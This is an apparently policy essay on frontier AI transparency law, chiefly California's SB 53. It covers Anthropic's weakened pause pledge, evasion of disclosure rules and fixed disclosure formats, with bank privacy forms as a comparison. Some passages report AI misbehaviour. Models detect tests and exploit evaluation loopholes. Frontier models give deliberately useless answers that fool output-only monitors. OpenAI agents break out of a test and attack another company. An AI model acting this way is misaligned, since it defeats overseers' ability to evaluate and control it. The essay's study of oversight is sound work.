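Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 did. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

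The reason was competition. A developer that stops alone loses ground to its rivals without making their models safer, and the pause could make things worse if those rivals are less careful. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a wider pause, but no company has offered to stop first. The Future of Life Institute notes that these calls depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopping at once on verifiable terms.

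Critics can accept that reasoning and still object that the pledge mattered most in the situation the new condition excludes, a close race in which everyone is tempted to cut corners. The index's reviewers called this sort of revision a "moving goalpost", and the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from abandoning its pause pledge. If the pledge appeared only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that policy is not Anthropic's legal framework, the act's amendment rule did not apply. If the rule did apply, Anthropic only had to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. In a December blog post that Wu quotes, the company had praised the law for ensuring that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The act guarantees only that such changes are public, and Anthropic made this one publicly.

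The false-statement clause may even encourage retreats of this kind. Suppose a company has privately decided not to pause while a rival is close behind. Leaving the old pledge on its website would mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, so its lawyers should tell it to delete the pledge. Readers would then get an accurate account of a weaker policy, which is useful but probably not what most supporters of the law intended.

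Version 3.0 also relies more on reporting. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the current policy's use of risk reports and outside reviewers as unusually open by industry standards. Anthropic gave up a promise to act in a certain way and took on more duties to explain its actions. Whether that is a good exchange depends on whether anyone responds to the reports.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Comparing the four companies' frameworks is therefore less useful as a check on any one of them, because none stands out.

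### Redactions, minor updates and late reports

SB 53 makes redaction a fairly unattractive way to hide something, because the developer has to mark the gap and keep the original text. A developer can avoid both requirements by simply writing less. The sentence "We tested our safeguards and addressed the issues we found" conceals more than a redacted paragraph about a failed safeguard, and it leaves no original to subpoena, apart from whatever internal records exist. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a law firm's summary, warns clients against excessive redaction but not against vagueness.

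The best-known redacted document is Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that key sections remain redacted and the capability evaluations rely substantially on internal methods, so outsiders cannot reproduce the safety claims. They also call this the most cooperative disclosure regime currently observable, since Anthropic published a technical report and the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated the model independently. Anthropic also had a strong security reason to redact. The Future of Life Institute says the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, so a full account of its abilities could have helped attackers.

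A developer can avoid a new transparency report by treating a release as a minor update. SB 53 doesn't specify which earlier version to compare the model with. If each of eight updates in a year raises the score on a virology test by five points, none looks substantial compared with the one before it, yet the last model scores 40 points above the model in the published report. The act counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold, so a developer can't stay under it by splitting the training into stages. The act is less clear about a small model trained on the outputs of a large one, because it doesn't state that the large model's computing power counts towards the small one's total.

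OpenAI made a version of this argument before SB 53 existed, when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card on the ground that it was not a frontier model. That description may have been reasonable, since GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model. Under SB 53, a computing threshold determines which models count, so OpenAI could no longer choose the label, but it would still decide whether a modification was substantial.

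Late publication is the easiest evasion to catch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published the model card about three weeks later. SB 53 requires the transparency report before or at release, with no exception for experimental models that the public can use, so a large developer that did the same today would violate the act. Anyone could prove it by comparing two dates. A developer has more room to delay when the deadline runs from the date it learned of an event, as it does for incident reports.

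### Tests that come out safe

The most damaging route may be a poor choice of test, because everything that the developer then publishes is true.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task each time it tries, and the developer's limit is a success rate of 50%. If testers allow one attempt per task, the model scores about 10% and passes. If they allow 20 attempts and count the task as solved when any attempt works, the expected score is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, and the model fails. Someone trying to build a weapon can usually try more than once, so the second figure may be more relevant. SB 53 lets the developer choose either procedure, and the developer need not state in a summary how many attempts testers allowed.

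The number of attempts is only one such choice. Testers can also use easy questions, withhold tools that a real attacker would have, or skip an entire subject. The Future of Life Institute criticizes xAI for publishing no data on whether its models can do AI research and development. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 study of attack success rates, the share of attempts to defeat a model's safeguards that succeed. The study found that differences between reported rates often came from measurement choices rather than the quality of the attacks. This can make published rates hard for specialists to compare, and harder still for journalists.

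A developer can also end up with an uninformative test by accident. Bengio and colleagues report that models notice when they are being tested and have become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an experiment in which frontier models gave deliberately useless answers to harmful requests, which fooled every monitor that judged only the output. A company that used those monitors in good faith would report results that meant very little.

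### Results without a method

Readers could detect a weak test if they could see how it worked. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that they usually can't, especially when the stakes are high. Researchers who claim a high score on an image-recognition test normally publish their code and use a fixed set of images, so anyone can rerun the experiment. But when a company claims that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous help with biological weapons, it almost never publishes the testing protocol or explains its threshold. The paper calls this pattern an "evidential inversion".

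One of its examples is the claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench, a public collection of such prompts. To evaluate that figure, a reader needs the exact prompts, the rules for deciding what counts as a refusal, the model version, and a reason to think 94% is enough. Developers typically withhold the prompts and omit the raters' instructions. The published figure would be the same whether the model responded to the remaining 6% with mild insults or with working recipes for nerve gas.

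The position paper lists typical gaps as illustrations. It doesn't count how many published claims have each gap, so it is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how common it is.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose tying the strength of a developer's claim to the evidence that someone else has examined. If the evidence is safe to release, the developer publishes it and can make the claim in full. If the evidence is dangerous, reviewers see it in confidence, and the developer can make a strong but qualified claim. If even confidential review is impossible, the developer may mention the result as background but may not use it to conclude that the model is below a danger threshold. They wrote these rules for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but a legislature could borrow the principle. SB 53 currently lets a large developer write "below our threshold"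 in its transparency report even if nobody outside the company has seen the evidence.

### Models the public never sees

SB 53 requires confidential summaries of risk assessments for models that stay inside the company, but no public report. Developers increasingly use such models to build the next ones. Charnock and colleagues, who studied what companies should disclose about this use, count a model as internally deployed if it performs privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even when customers can also use it. If the definition excluded models that customers can use, a developer could release a limited version of a model, publish a report on it, and not disclose the more autonomous work that the same model does inside the company.

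Their list of disclosures shows how specific a summary could be. It includes:

- how internal models relate to the ones on sale
- what share of the computing power used to run models goes to internal ones
- how the models score on public tests of AI research and programming
- whether staff have tried to make a model fool the systems that monitor it
- roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are

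California does not require any of these, although a developer could fill in most of them in a few pages and an official could compare the answers from one quarter to the next.

Some companies already disclose part of this. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was "widely used internally" late in its development and that it had raised staff productivity about fourfold on average. The company also let David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking some of its internal monitoring and security systems. Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new vulnerabilities. This is a good reason to let outsiders test such systems.

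They also take the reasons for secrecy seriously. Rivals who learned that a developer had shifted a lot of computing power to internal use could infer a training run months before release and speed up their own work. Details of the monitoring could help attackers or a misaligned model avoid it. They think confidential filings and delayed publication would deal with most of these problems, but they acknowledge that these measures cannot fully address another motive for secrecy, embarrassment. A company whose models work for days with little human supervision may not want a regulator to know.

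### Twelve questions and some very short answers

California has already tested, on a small scale, what developers do when a law lists subjects without saying how much detail to give. AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed on 28 September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. It took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as SB 53. AB 2013 concerns data rather than catastrophic risk, but the largest developers are subject to both laws.

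The summary must cover twelve items:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, in general ranges
4. the types of data points
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the data
7. whether it includes personal information
8. whether it includes aggregate consumer information
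9. how the developer cleaned or modified the data
10. when the data was collected
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which computers generate

According to a Mondaq legal briefing, it remains unclear how much detail the law requires for each item. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what three developers posted, and each handled this uncertainty differently. OpenAI published a short document that lists "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", information from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Those categories would fit almost any large language model. Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail, tried to address every item, and described some of its methods for acquiring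 and processing data. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

Google's statement addresses items the law lists without quite answering them. The law requires developers to state whether their datasets include protected material, and Google says that they "may include or reference" it. Developers must also state separately whether the datasets include personal information and whether they include aggregate consumer information. Google says that some include "aggregate consumer information and/or personal information", so a reader learns that at least one of the two is present but cannot tell which.

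The legislature was partly responsible for the vagueness. Earlier versions of the bill required "a description" of the data. After companies objected that the bill threatened trade secrets and used unclear terms, the legislature amended it to require only a high-level summary, with ranges instead of exact numbers of data points.

Shen and colleagues diagnose three fallacies in such laws, each of which they describe as a gap:

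- **Specification.** The required facts do not serve the stated goal. An author who wants to know whether a developer used her novel needs to be able to search the training data for it. A statement that the data includes copyrighted books doesn't help her, and no current law that they examined requires more.
- **Enforcement.** AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty of its own. The authors expect the state to rely on its general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Officials also can't verify most of the statements by testing the finished model.
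- **Impact.** Even accurate disclosures may change nothing. Few people read them, and if every good model trains on most of the internet, customers who dislike that have nowhere else to go.

A developer that admits to using copyrighted books gives evidence to the authors who might sue it. Mondaq warns that the disclosure law could be said to put a company permanently "on notice" of other people's rights. A $2,500 penalty is trivial next to a copyright claim over millions of works, and Shen and colleagues think a rational developer may prefer to break the law. xAI has instead challenged it in federal court.

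SB 53 is better on some of these points. It names the Attorney General as enforcer, allows penalties 400 times as large, and prohibits misleading statements. But its requirements are about as vague, since "summaries" of risk assessments leave as much open as a "high-level summary" of data. A transparency report can also create legal risk, because a family suing over a disaster would want to quote it. Three statements are a small sample, but the companies that wrote them also publish SB 53 documents, and two of the three wrote very little when the law allowed it.

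### How much do developers disclose?

The simplest measure is whether a company has published a safety framework at all. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments to publish one, and twelve had done so by December 2025.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose 2024 edition the California Report cited, scores each developer out of 100 on what it discloses about its data, its models and their use. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the average in the 2025 edition was 40. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for basic information about the model. No developer adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, an overlap that can make a model look more capable than it is. These scores predate SB 53, so they show what developers disclosed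 when almost nothing was compulsory. The index also measures openness in general, and much of what it counts has little to do with catastrophic risk.

The AI Safety Index covers the first months of the new law. Its panel graded companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the published grades are averages of the experts' marks. The table shows the five American companies.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Overall, winter 2025 |
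|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D |
| xAI | F | D | D | D |

Since the previous edition, one of these companies has improved, two have declined and two have kept the same grade. Five months is too short to judge SB 53, and the overall grades also reflect matters the act doesn't cover, such as military contracts. The spread in grades for information sharing is more informative. They still run from B+ to D, although American law places the same duties on all large frontier developers. A law with demanding minimum contents would presumably have raised the lowest grades.

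The grades also have weaknesses. Each expert weighted the indicators in their own way, and the information-sharing grade depends partly on items such as whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of the seven graders founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53. A sceptic could reasonably treat the letter grades as informed opinion and rely more on the underlying evidence.

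### Telling caution from concealment

A company may publish a thin report because it is hiding something, but it may also be protecting a trade secret, keeping instructions for making a weapon from attackers, or struggling to interpret its own tests. Outsiders can't see the company's motives, but they can look at how it withholds information.

The kind of fact a developer leaves out is one clue to evasion. Prompts that defeat a safeguard would help an attacker, and a training recipe would help a rival. But the number of attempts that testers allowed, the date of the test and the name of the outside laboratory would rarely help an attacker or a rival, so security and trade secrecy are poor explanations for omitting them.

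A regulator could also compare a developer's disclosures with those of its competitors. Anthropic described how it processes its training data, so if Google and OpenAI say they cannot, the regulator could ask for a specific reason. They may have one, since a method can be valuable to one company and ordinary to another.

Selective precision is more suspicious than general vagueness. If a developer reports exact scores for the tests its model passed and only "acceptable" for the rest, uncertainty probably isn't the cause, because a company that could measure one could usually measure the other. Uncertainty also probably doesn't explain why a figure appears in three successive reports and is missing from the fourth. A company that is honestly uncertain tends to state what it could not establish and what it did as a result. OpenAI did this when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity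 while conceding that it lacked definitive proof.

Confidential access is the best test of whether a company's claim to secrecy is genuine. A company with a real secret can show the evidence to a reviewer who is bound not to reveal it, as Anthropic has done with METR, and loses little by doing so. Refusing both publication and confidential review is much harder to justify, though a company may still have a reason, such as material so dangerous that it limits access even among its own staff.

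All of these clues can mislead, and a well-advised company could learn to imitate an honest one. But the Attorney General does not have to prove motive to enforce most of SB 53. A framework that omits one of the ten subjects violates the act even if the omission was innocent. Motive matters more to legislators choosing a remedy, since a higher penalty will not make a company disclose what it has never managed to measure.

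## Would a fixed statement format make disclosures harder to evade?

If a law only lists the subjects a disclosure must cover, a developer can address every one and report very little. A fixed statement format removes some of that freedom by prescribing a form, a set of fields or the exact wording, though formats that prescribe less are easier to evade.

### Five degrees of fixity

| Degree | What the law fixes | What the company still chooses | Real example |
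|---|---|---|---|
| Free narrative | That a statement must exist, and roughly what about | Detail, order and wording | SB 53's confidential summaries of internal-use assessments |
| List of subjects | The topics | How much to say on each | SB 53's safety framework, with its ten subjects |
| Form with defined fields | The separate facts, sometimes with units | The wording inside each field | The EU's Model Documentation Form |
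| Prescribed sentence with blanks or closed answers | The sentence and the permitted answers | Which permitted answer to give | The American model privacy form for banks |
| Wording prescribed in full | Every word | Nothing, once the duty applies | The 1966 warning on American cigarette packets |

SB 53 belongs mainly in the second row. The act standardizes only the topics of its disclosures, although *Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, calls the disclosures "standardized". Some basic items in the transparency report, such as the release date and supported languages, are close to fields in a form, but none of them concerns danger.

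### The two European forms

The EU has gone further than California, though on other subjects. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form, which signatories can use to compile the technical documentation that Article 53 of the AI Act requires. Its fields cover:

- the provider's legal name, the model's name, proof of its authenticity, its release dates and any earlier model it builds on
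- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the types and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- distribution channels, licences, acceptable and intended uses, and what other companies need in order to build on the model
- the main steps of training and the reasons for the design choices
- the type, origin, quantity and selection of the data, and the measures against unsuitable or biased material
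- training time, computing power and energy use

Some of these fields leave little room for evasion because they require specific facts instead of general statements. In the software vendor Dastra's copy of the *Model Documentation Form*, providers must give the model's name as a unique identifier, such as "Llama 3.1-405B", and list the publicly available versions.

The second form is the Commission's three-part template for the public summary of training content, issued in July 2025. In the first part, the provider identifies itself and the model, and gives the kinds of data, their approximate size, the languages and the latest collection date. The second part covers public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, material scraped from the web, user data, synthetic data and any other sources. For scraped material, the provider names its crawlers, gives the collection period and lists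 the internet domains that supplied the most content. In the third part, the provider describes how it respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

The template restricts some answers to ticked boxes and allows short descriptions for others. An author can learn far more from a list of named domains than from "publicly available data", the description OpenAI gave under California's AB 2013, which sets no format. But a ticked box can also reveal very little. For the amount of text, the middle option runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so two models whose training text differs ten-thousandfold can have the same box ticked.

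Neither form has a field for a danger threshold, a test result that crossed one, or a missing safeguard. Those matters go into the model report under the Code's Safety and Security Chapter, which prescribes the contents but leaves most of the wording to the company. The EU thus uses its most rigid formats for data and energy, and a looser one for catastrophic risk. One reason is that energy use, unlike "acceptable risk", has a unit of measurement. But neither form has a field for whether a particular safeguard was running on a particular day, even though that is also a plain fact.

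The public doesn't see the completed documentation form. The *Model Documentation Form* uses crosses beside each field to mark who may receive the information. Providers must give companies that build on the model the information marked for them, even if those companies don't ask, but the AI Office and national authorities get theirs only on request.

### One missing safeguard, stated five ways

Suppose a developer called Tarnbrook has a safety framework, version 3.2. Section 4.1 sets a limit of 60% on a test of virology skills. If a model scores higher, Tarnbrook may release it only with two safeguards: a filter that blocks dangerous answers (section 5.1), and trained staff who review, within an hour, every conversation the filter flags (section 5.2). The new model, Tarn 4, scores 71%. Tarnbrook releases it on 14 May 2027 with the filter running but has hired no reviewers.

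The release violates the framework and therefore SB 53. The drafts below show what Tarnbrook's lawyers might write, depending on how fixed the statement format is.

As free narrative:

> Safety is central to everything we build. Tarn 4 went through extensive testing before release, and we have introduced strong protections against misuse in biology.

A prosecutor could argue that this is a half-truth, but would first have to learn about the reviewers from somewhere else.

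Under a list of subjects:

> **Thresholds.** We assessed Tarn 4 against our threshold for biological risk and considered the result in our release decision.
>
> **Safeguards.** We apply safeguards in light of our assessments and continue to strengthen them.

This covers both subjects. A reader learns that a threshold exists, but not that the model crossed it.

In a form with defined fields:

> Framework applied: version 3.2
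>
> Threshold: 60% (section 4.1)
>
> Result: 71%
>
> Safeguards required: sections 5.1 and 5.2
>
> Status of safeguards: The filter is deployed, and staff review is being phased in.

The fixed format makes the crossed threshold public. But the last field is still free text, so a developer could write "being phased in" whether it has 40 reviewers or has only advertised for them.

As prescribed sentences with closed answers:

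> Threshold in section 4.1 of framework version 3.2: **reached** / ~~not reached~~ on 20 April 2027.
>
> Safeguard required by section 5.1 of framework version 3.2: **in place** / ~~not in place~~ on 14 May 2027.
>
> Safeguard required by section 5.2 of framework version 3.2: ~~in place~~ / **not in place** on 14 May 2027.
>
> Signed: J. Okafor, Chief Technology Officer, 14 May 2027.

Under a fixed format, Tarnbrook can no longer describe the gap in reassuring language. It can admit the gap, lie about it, delay the release or hire the reviewers. Officer certification also works better than it would with a long report, because Okafor certifies only three facts, which she can check in an afternoon.

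With the wording prescribed in full:

> The developer released this model without a safeguard that its own safety framework requires.

This version is the easiest to understand and the hardest to soften. But it doesn't identify the safeguard, and it would read the same whether Tarnbrook had missed one safeguard or nine. It is also the most likely to provoke a First Amendment challenge.

### Which evasions survive

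| Evasion | Free narrative | List of subjects | Defined fields | Closed answers | Full wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague language | Open | Open | Partly closed | Closed | Closed |
| Silence about the gap | Open | Open | Partly closed | Closed | Partly closed |
| Moved definitions | Open | Open | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Weak tests | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| A badly written framework | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

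A developer can evade a rule by changing what it means and then claiming to have followed it. For example, Tarnbrook could amend section 5.2 on 10 May so that staff need only review flagged conversations "within a reasonable time". A narrative claim of compliance would hide this change. A form that requires a version number wouldn't prevent the change, but Tarnbrook would have to write "version 3.3", and anyone could compare that version with the previous one.

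No statement format can prevent a company from using a weak test. If Tarnbrook had used a weaker test and the model had scored 40%, the company could truthfully have struck out "reached" and would not have had to apply any safeguards. Extra fields, such as how many attempts testers allowed per question and which tools the model had, would at least let a specialist recognize a weak test.

A vague framework is a harder problem, because closed answers are only as precise as the framework they refer to. If section 5.2 had required "appropriate human oversight", Tarnbrook could have answered "in place" even if its only oversight was one employee who looked at the logs on Fridays. A legislature that wants closed answers therefore also has to require developers to number the safeguards in their frameworks and say what counts as having each one in place.

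Closed answers could even favor companies with weaker frameworks. A developer whose framework requires twelve safeguards may have to admit that one is missing, while a rival whose framework requires only two weak ones can report that both are in place. SB 53 already gives companies a reason to promise less, and closed answers would strengthen it. Printing the text of each required safeguard next to the answer would help careful readers spot weak frameworks, but only a legal minimum for the framework would remove the incentive.

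The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also shows why a form needs more than two answers, "in place" and "not in place". OpenAI's critics thought its framework required safeguards against misalignment, and OpenAI thought it did not, so OpenAI could have objected that neither answer was fair. A workable form needs a third option, "not required", but developers who want to evade the form will choose it. The form should therefore require any developer who picks that option to cite the passage that exempts the model and the evidence that the exemption applies. OpenAI's form would then have recorded the disagreement on release day, and the Attorney General's staff would have seen it without reading a long technical report.

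### What happened with the bank form

The best evidence on closed answers comes from American banking. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial institutions to tell customers each year how they share personal information. The first notices were long, and their wording varied so much, even between banks with the same practices, that customers could hardly compare them. *Levy Hastak Report* tested four styles of notice on 1,032 people in shopping malls, including one built around a table and one in prose. In 2009 eight federal agencies released a two-page model form with a table at its centre.

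The table lists up to seven reasons for sharing data, such as "for our marketing purposes". For each, the bank states whether it shares data and whether the customer can limit this sharing. The permitted answers are "Yes", "No" and "We don't share". Banks do not have to use the form, but those that do get a safe harbour, meaning regulators treat the form as satisfying the rules on what a notice must contain.

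Cranor, Idouchi and colleagues (2013), in *Are They Actually Any Different?*, used this uniformity to examine a whole industry's forms by computer. They searched the websites of 6,701 institutions listed in a federal directory for the form's standard heading, and wrote a program to read what they found. They obtained usable forms from 3,422 institutions. When they checked 50 forms by hand, the program had read each section correctly in at least 90% of them.

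The banks differed a great deal. About 75% said they did not share data for joint marketing with other financial companies, while 22% said they did and gave customers no way to refuse. More importantly for enforcement, 24 institutions appeared to be breaking the law by their own account. They reported a kind of sharing that customers have a legal right to limit, but said customers could not limit it. Another 15 answered "Yes" when asked whether they shared data, then "We don't share" in the next column.

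The 24 banks are only 0.7% of the sample, and some may have filled in the form wrongly while treating their customers lawfully. But a handful of academics found them without a subpoena, a complaint or a visit. Nobody could do the same with today's frontier safety frameworks, because software can't reliably find contradictions between paragraphs of careful prose. A form makes violations easy to find, but someone still has to look for them, and Cranor and colleagues asked why the regulators had not already done so.

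The form's other sections worked less well. Banks must list the kinds of information they collect, but the instructions require them to name Social Security numbers and exactly five more items from a menu of 23. A bank that collects all 23 has to leave out 18, so customers can't conclude that a bank doesn't collect an item because it isn't listed. In a similar section, banks choose five items from a menu of 34 occasions on which they collect data. The five most common choices were the first five on the menu.

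Cranor and colleagues think the safe harbour may have substantially reduced what customers could learn. In a random sample of 50 institutions, only 19 had a separate online privacy policy. The others relied on the short form, so experts and journalists had no fuller document to inspect. The researchers can't prove the safe harbour was responsible, since some of those institutions might never have written a longer policy anyway.

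### The same form, more than ten years later

Xian, Kumar and colleagues studied the form again between October 2024 and January 2025, this time comparing each bank's form with its other privacy policies. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) covers the 2,073 largest American commercial banks whose websites they could reach.

Compliance with the form itself had become very good. Almost every bank that reported sharing that customers may limit now offered a way to limit it, and the rate of violations was lower than in 2013. The study can't show why, because the two samples differ and banks may have responded to the earlier findings or to their regulators, or may have had better software.

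Banks' other policies often did not match what they stated on the form. On the form, 1,860 banks stated that they did not share data with unrelated companies for those companies' marketing, but 494 of them disclosed related sharing in other policies, most often through tracking cookies that they let outside companies place on their websites. Across every kind of marketing on the form, Xian and colleagues found such a mismatch at 505 banks, or 55% of those that had both the form and another policy.

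Most of these banks were probably not lying. The form covers financial information, such as income and account balances, but usually not browsing records. "No" was therefore the correct answer, but it misled anyone who thought the question was about personal data in general. The banks' other policies were also unreliable. Of the 1,252 banks with third-party marketing cookies on their sites, only 184 mentioned such cookies in any policy.

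A form for frontier AI could fail in the same way. Suppose developers had to answer "Has any model reached your threshold for cyberattacks?" and the law defined "model" as one available to customers. A company could truthfully answer "No" while using a far more capable model internally. The definitions of the terms in a closed question therefore deserve as much attention from legislators as the question's wording.

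Neither study measures the form's effect, because there was no similar group of banks without the form for comparison. Both also rely mainly on what banks wrote, although Xian and colleagues could test the cookies directly. The studies show that closed answers make statements comparable and contradictions visible, but this does not ensure that the statements are true. Shen and colleagues report that when the US Food and Drug Administration sampled packaged foods in 1994, 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content, even though the label layout was strictly fixed.

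### Europe's templates for platform reports

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on how they moderate content. The largest platforms published their first reports in late 2023. Each used its own format and categories, so readers could not easily tell whether one platform removed more illegal material than another or just counted differently.

The European Commission adopted common templates in November 2024, in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835. Platforms had to start collecting data in the new format on 1 July 2025, and the first reports using it were due in early 2026. Each platform now fills in a spreadsheet with the number of orders from authorities, notices from users and items it restricted on its own initiative, sorted into standard categories of content. It also reports error rates for its automated tools and the number of moderators for each language.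 A separate section allows explanation in prose.

One round of harmonized reports is too little to judge whether the templates made platforms more honest or only made their reports more consistent. Even so, a regulator of frontier AI could follow the Commission's sequence. The Commission first let companies report in their own way, saw how the results differed, and then standardized the fields. Frontier developers have now published under SB 53 for almost a year, so a regulator could already compare their disclosures.

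The comparison with large platforms has limits. Counts are informative when a platform makes millions of moderation decisions, but a frontier developer may release five models a year, and a single missing safeguard matters more than any total.

### Do fixed forms age too fast?

Critics have a good case that fixed forms go out of date. The bank form listed the same seven reasons for sharing data in 2025 as in 2013, though banks had moved much of their business to apps and websites. AI changes faster than banking. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report their internal models' scores on two public tests of research and programming, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but concede that the best models may already score near the top of both. If a statute named those tests, companies might still be reporting near-perfect scores on them in 2030.

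A form can also omit a danger that nobody foresaw. A form drafted in 2024 would probably have covered biological weapons and customers who use a model to hack, but it is much less likely to have covered a developer's own agents breaking out of a test and attacking another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

Scheduled revision could keep a fixed form up to date. A legislature could set the kinds of answer in the statute, leave the list of questions to an agency, and make each edition of the form expire after two years. However, researchers can't compare answers to a question over time if the agency keeps rewriting it. The closed sentences in the Tarnbrook example would need less revision than most, because they refer to the developer's current framework and don't name a particular test or danger. If Tarnbrook added a section on runaway agents to its framework, the form would cover it the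 same day without being revised.

A free-text field beside the fixed ones would capture some of what the drafters missed. The bank form has one, headed "Other important information". Xian and colleagues found that 332 banks used it for notes about California, and 300 of those described extra limits on sharing for Californians. Another 20 said only that they did not share data "except as permitted by law", which sounds protective but allows any legal sharing. Because free text lets vague answers back in, it should supplement the closed answers, not replace any of them.

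### Box-ticking and empty answers

Another objection is that forms turn safety into clerical work. A company that has filled in every box may feel it has done enough, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers might treat any proposed standard as a ceiling. The banks that chose the first five items on the menu seem to have treated their form in roughly this way.

Box-ticking is mainly a problem when every company can honestly tick the same box, as with "Do you have a process for assessing risk?" A question like "Was the safeguard in section 5.2 in place on 14 May?" avoids this problem because the true answer depends on what the company did, and a false answer exposes the company and the officer who signed it to liability.

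Hintze's *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* argues against treating length as the main fault of privacy statements and replacing them with standard short forms. The same objection applies to AI disclosures. A developer's full technical report may bore the public, but a biologist can use it to find a flaw in a test, and OpenAI's critics used details in a system card to make their case about GPT-5.3-Codex. A fixed-format statement should go on the first page of the transparency report, followed by the full technical report.

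Companies like forms partly because they want to know when they have complied, and it is reasonable to offer them some safe-harbour protection in exchange for precise answers. But a rule that treats anyone who completes the form as having met the disclosure duty would protect Tarnbrook even if it wrote only "being phased in". A narrower rule would protect a developer only against the complaint that it had used the wrong format, and would leave it fully liable for a false, missing or misleading answer.

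Another safeguard from American securities law would fit well here. Under Rule 12b-20, a company filing a required report must add any further material information needed to keep the required statements from being misleading. Under a similar duty, a bank could still have answered "No" about sharing, but it would have had to mention the cookies. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might lead to a similar result, through an argument in court about whether a literally true answer misled anyone. An express duty would make it clearer what the person filling in the form has to do. It would also reintroduce judgement, but that is unavoidable because no list of questions can be complete and the company knows best what the list has missed.

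### Who has proposed fixed formats for frontier AI

Charnock and colleagues come fairly close to a fixed format in their proposal on internal models. Their question about how long models work without human steering has a nearly fixed set of answers ("seconds, minutes, hours, or days"), and their question about computing power requires an average over the month before publication. They recommend a new report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. But they leave the design of templates to later work, and only one of their four highest-priority disclosures requires a number.

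Other proposals standardize different parts of disclosure. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, launched a common questionnaire for companies that follow the G7's voluntary code on advanced AI. Companies answer it largely in prose, so it belongs near the second degree. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, lists what a developer should disclose about each chemical or biological test so that outsiders can judge the test's quality. It addresses the problem of weak tests, which closed answers do not, so STREAM and closed answers would complement each other.

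None of these would make a developer state, for each safeguard, whether it had done what its own framework required on the day it released a model. New York may be the easiest place to try this, because the new office in its Department of Financial Services could probably require such a form by rule. California's Office of Emergency Services appears to have no similar power over frameworks and transparency reports, so the legislature would have to act. The European Commission can ask a provider directly, without a form, but the public would not see the reply.

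## What happened when other industries were made to disclose?

Governments have long required employers, retailers, listed companies, social networks and restaurants to publish facts about themselves, and researchers have measured the results. Most of these requirements produced many documents but relatively little information. The reasons varied, and some apply more to frontier AI developers than others do.

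### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers employers in New York City that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor check the software for race and gender bias, and must post the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the software. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", for which the law sets no minimum. The ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the software selects most often, so if the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

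For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover the software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore have to publish an audit while another using the same software does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules cover its use, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

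An employer with nothing on its website may use no such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the law, or may have commissioned an audit and withheld a bad result. The study's term for this is "null compliance". Researchers can therefore count only the employers that comply.

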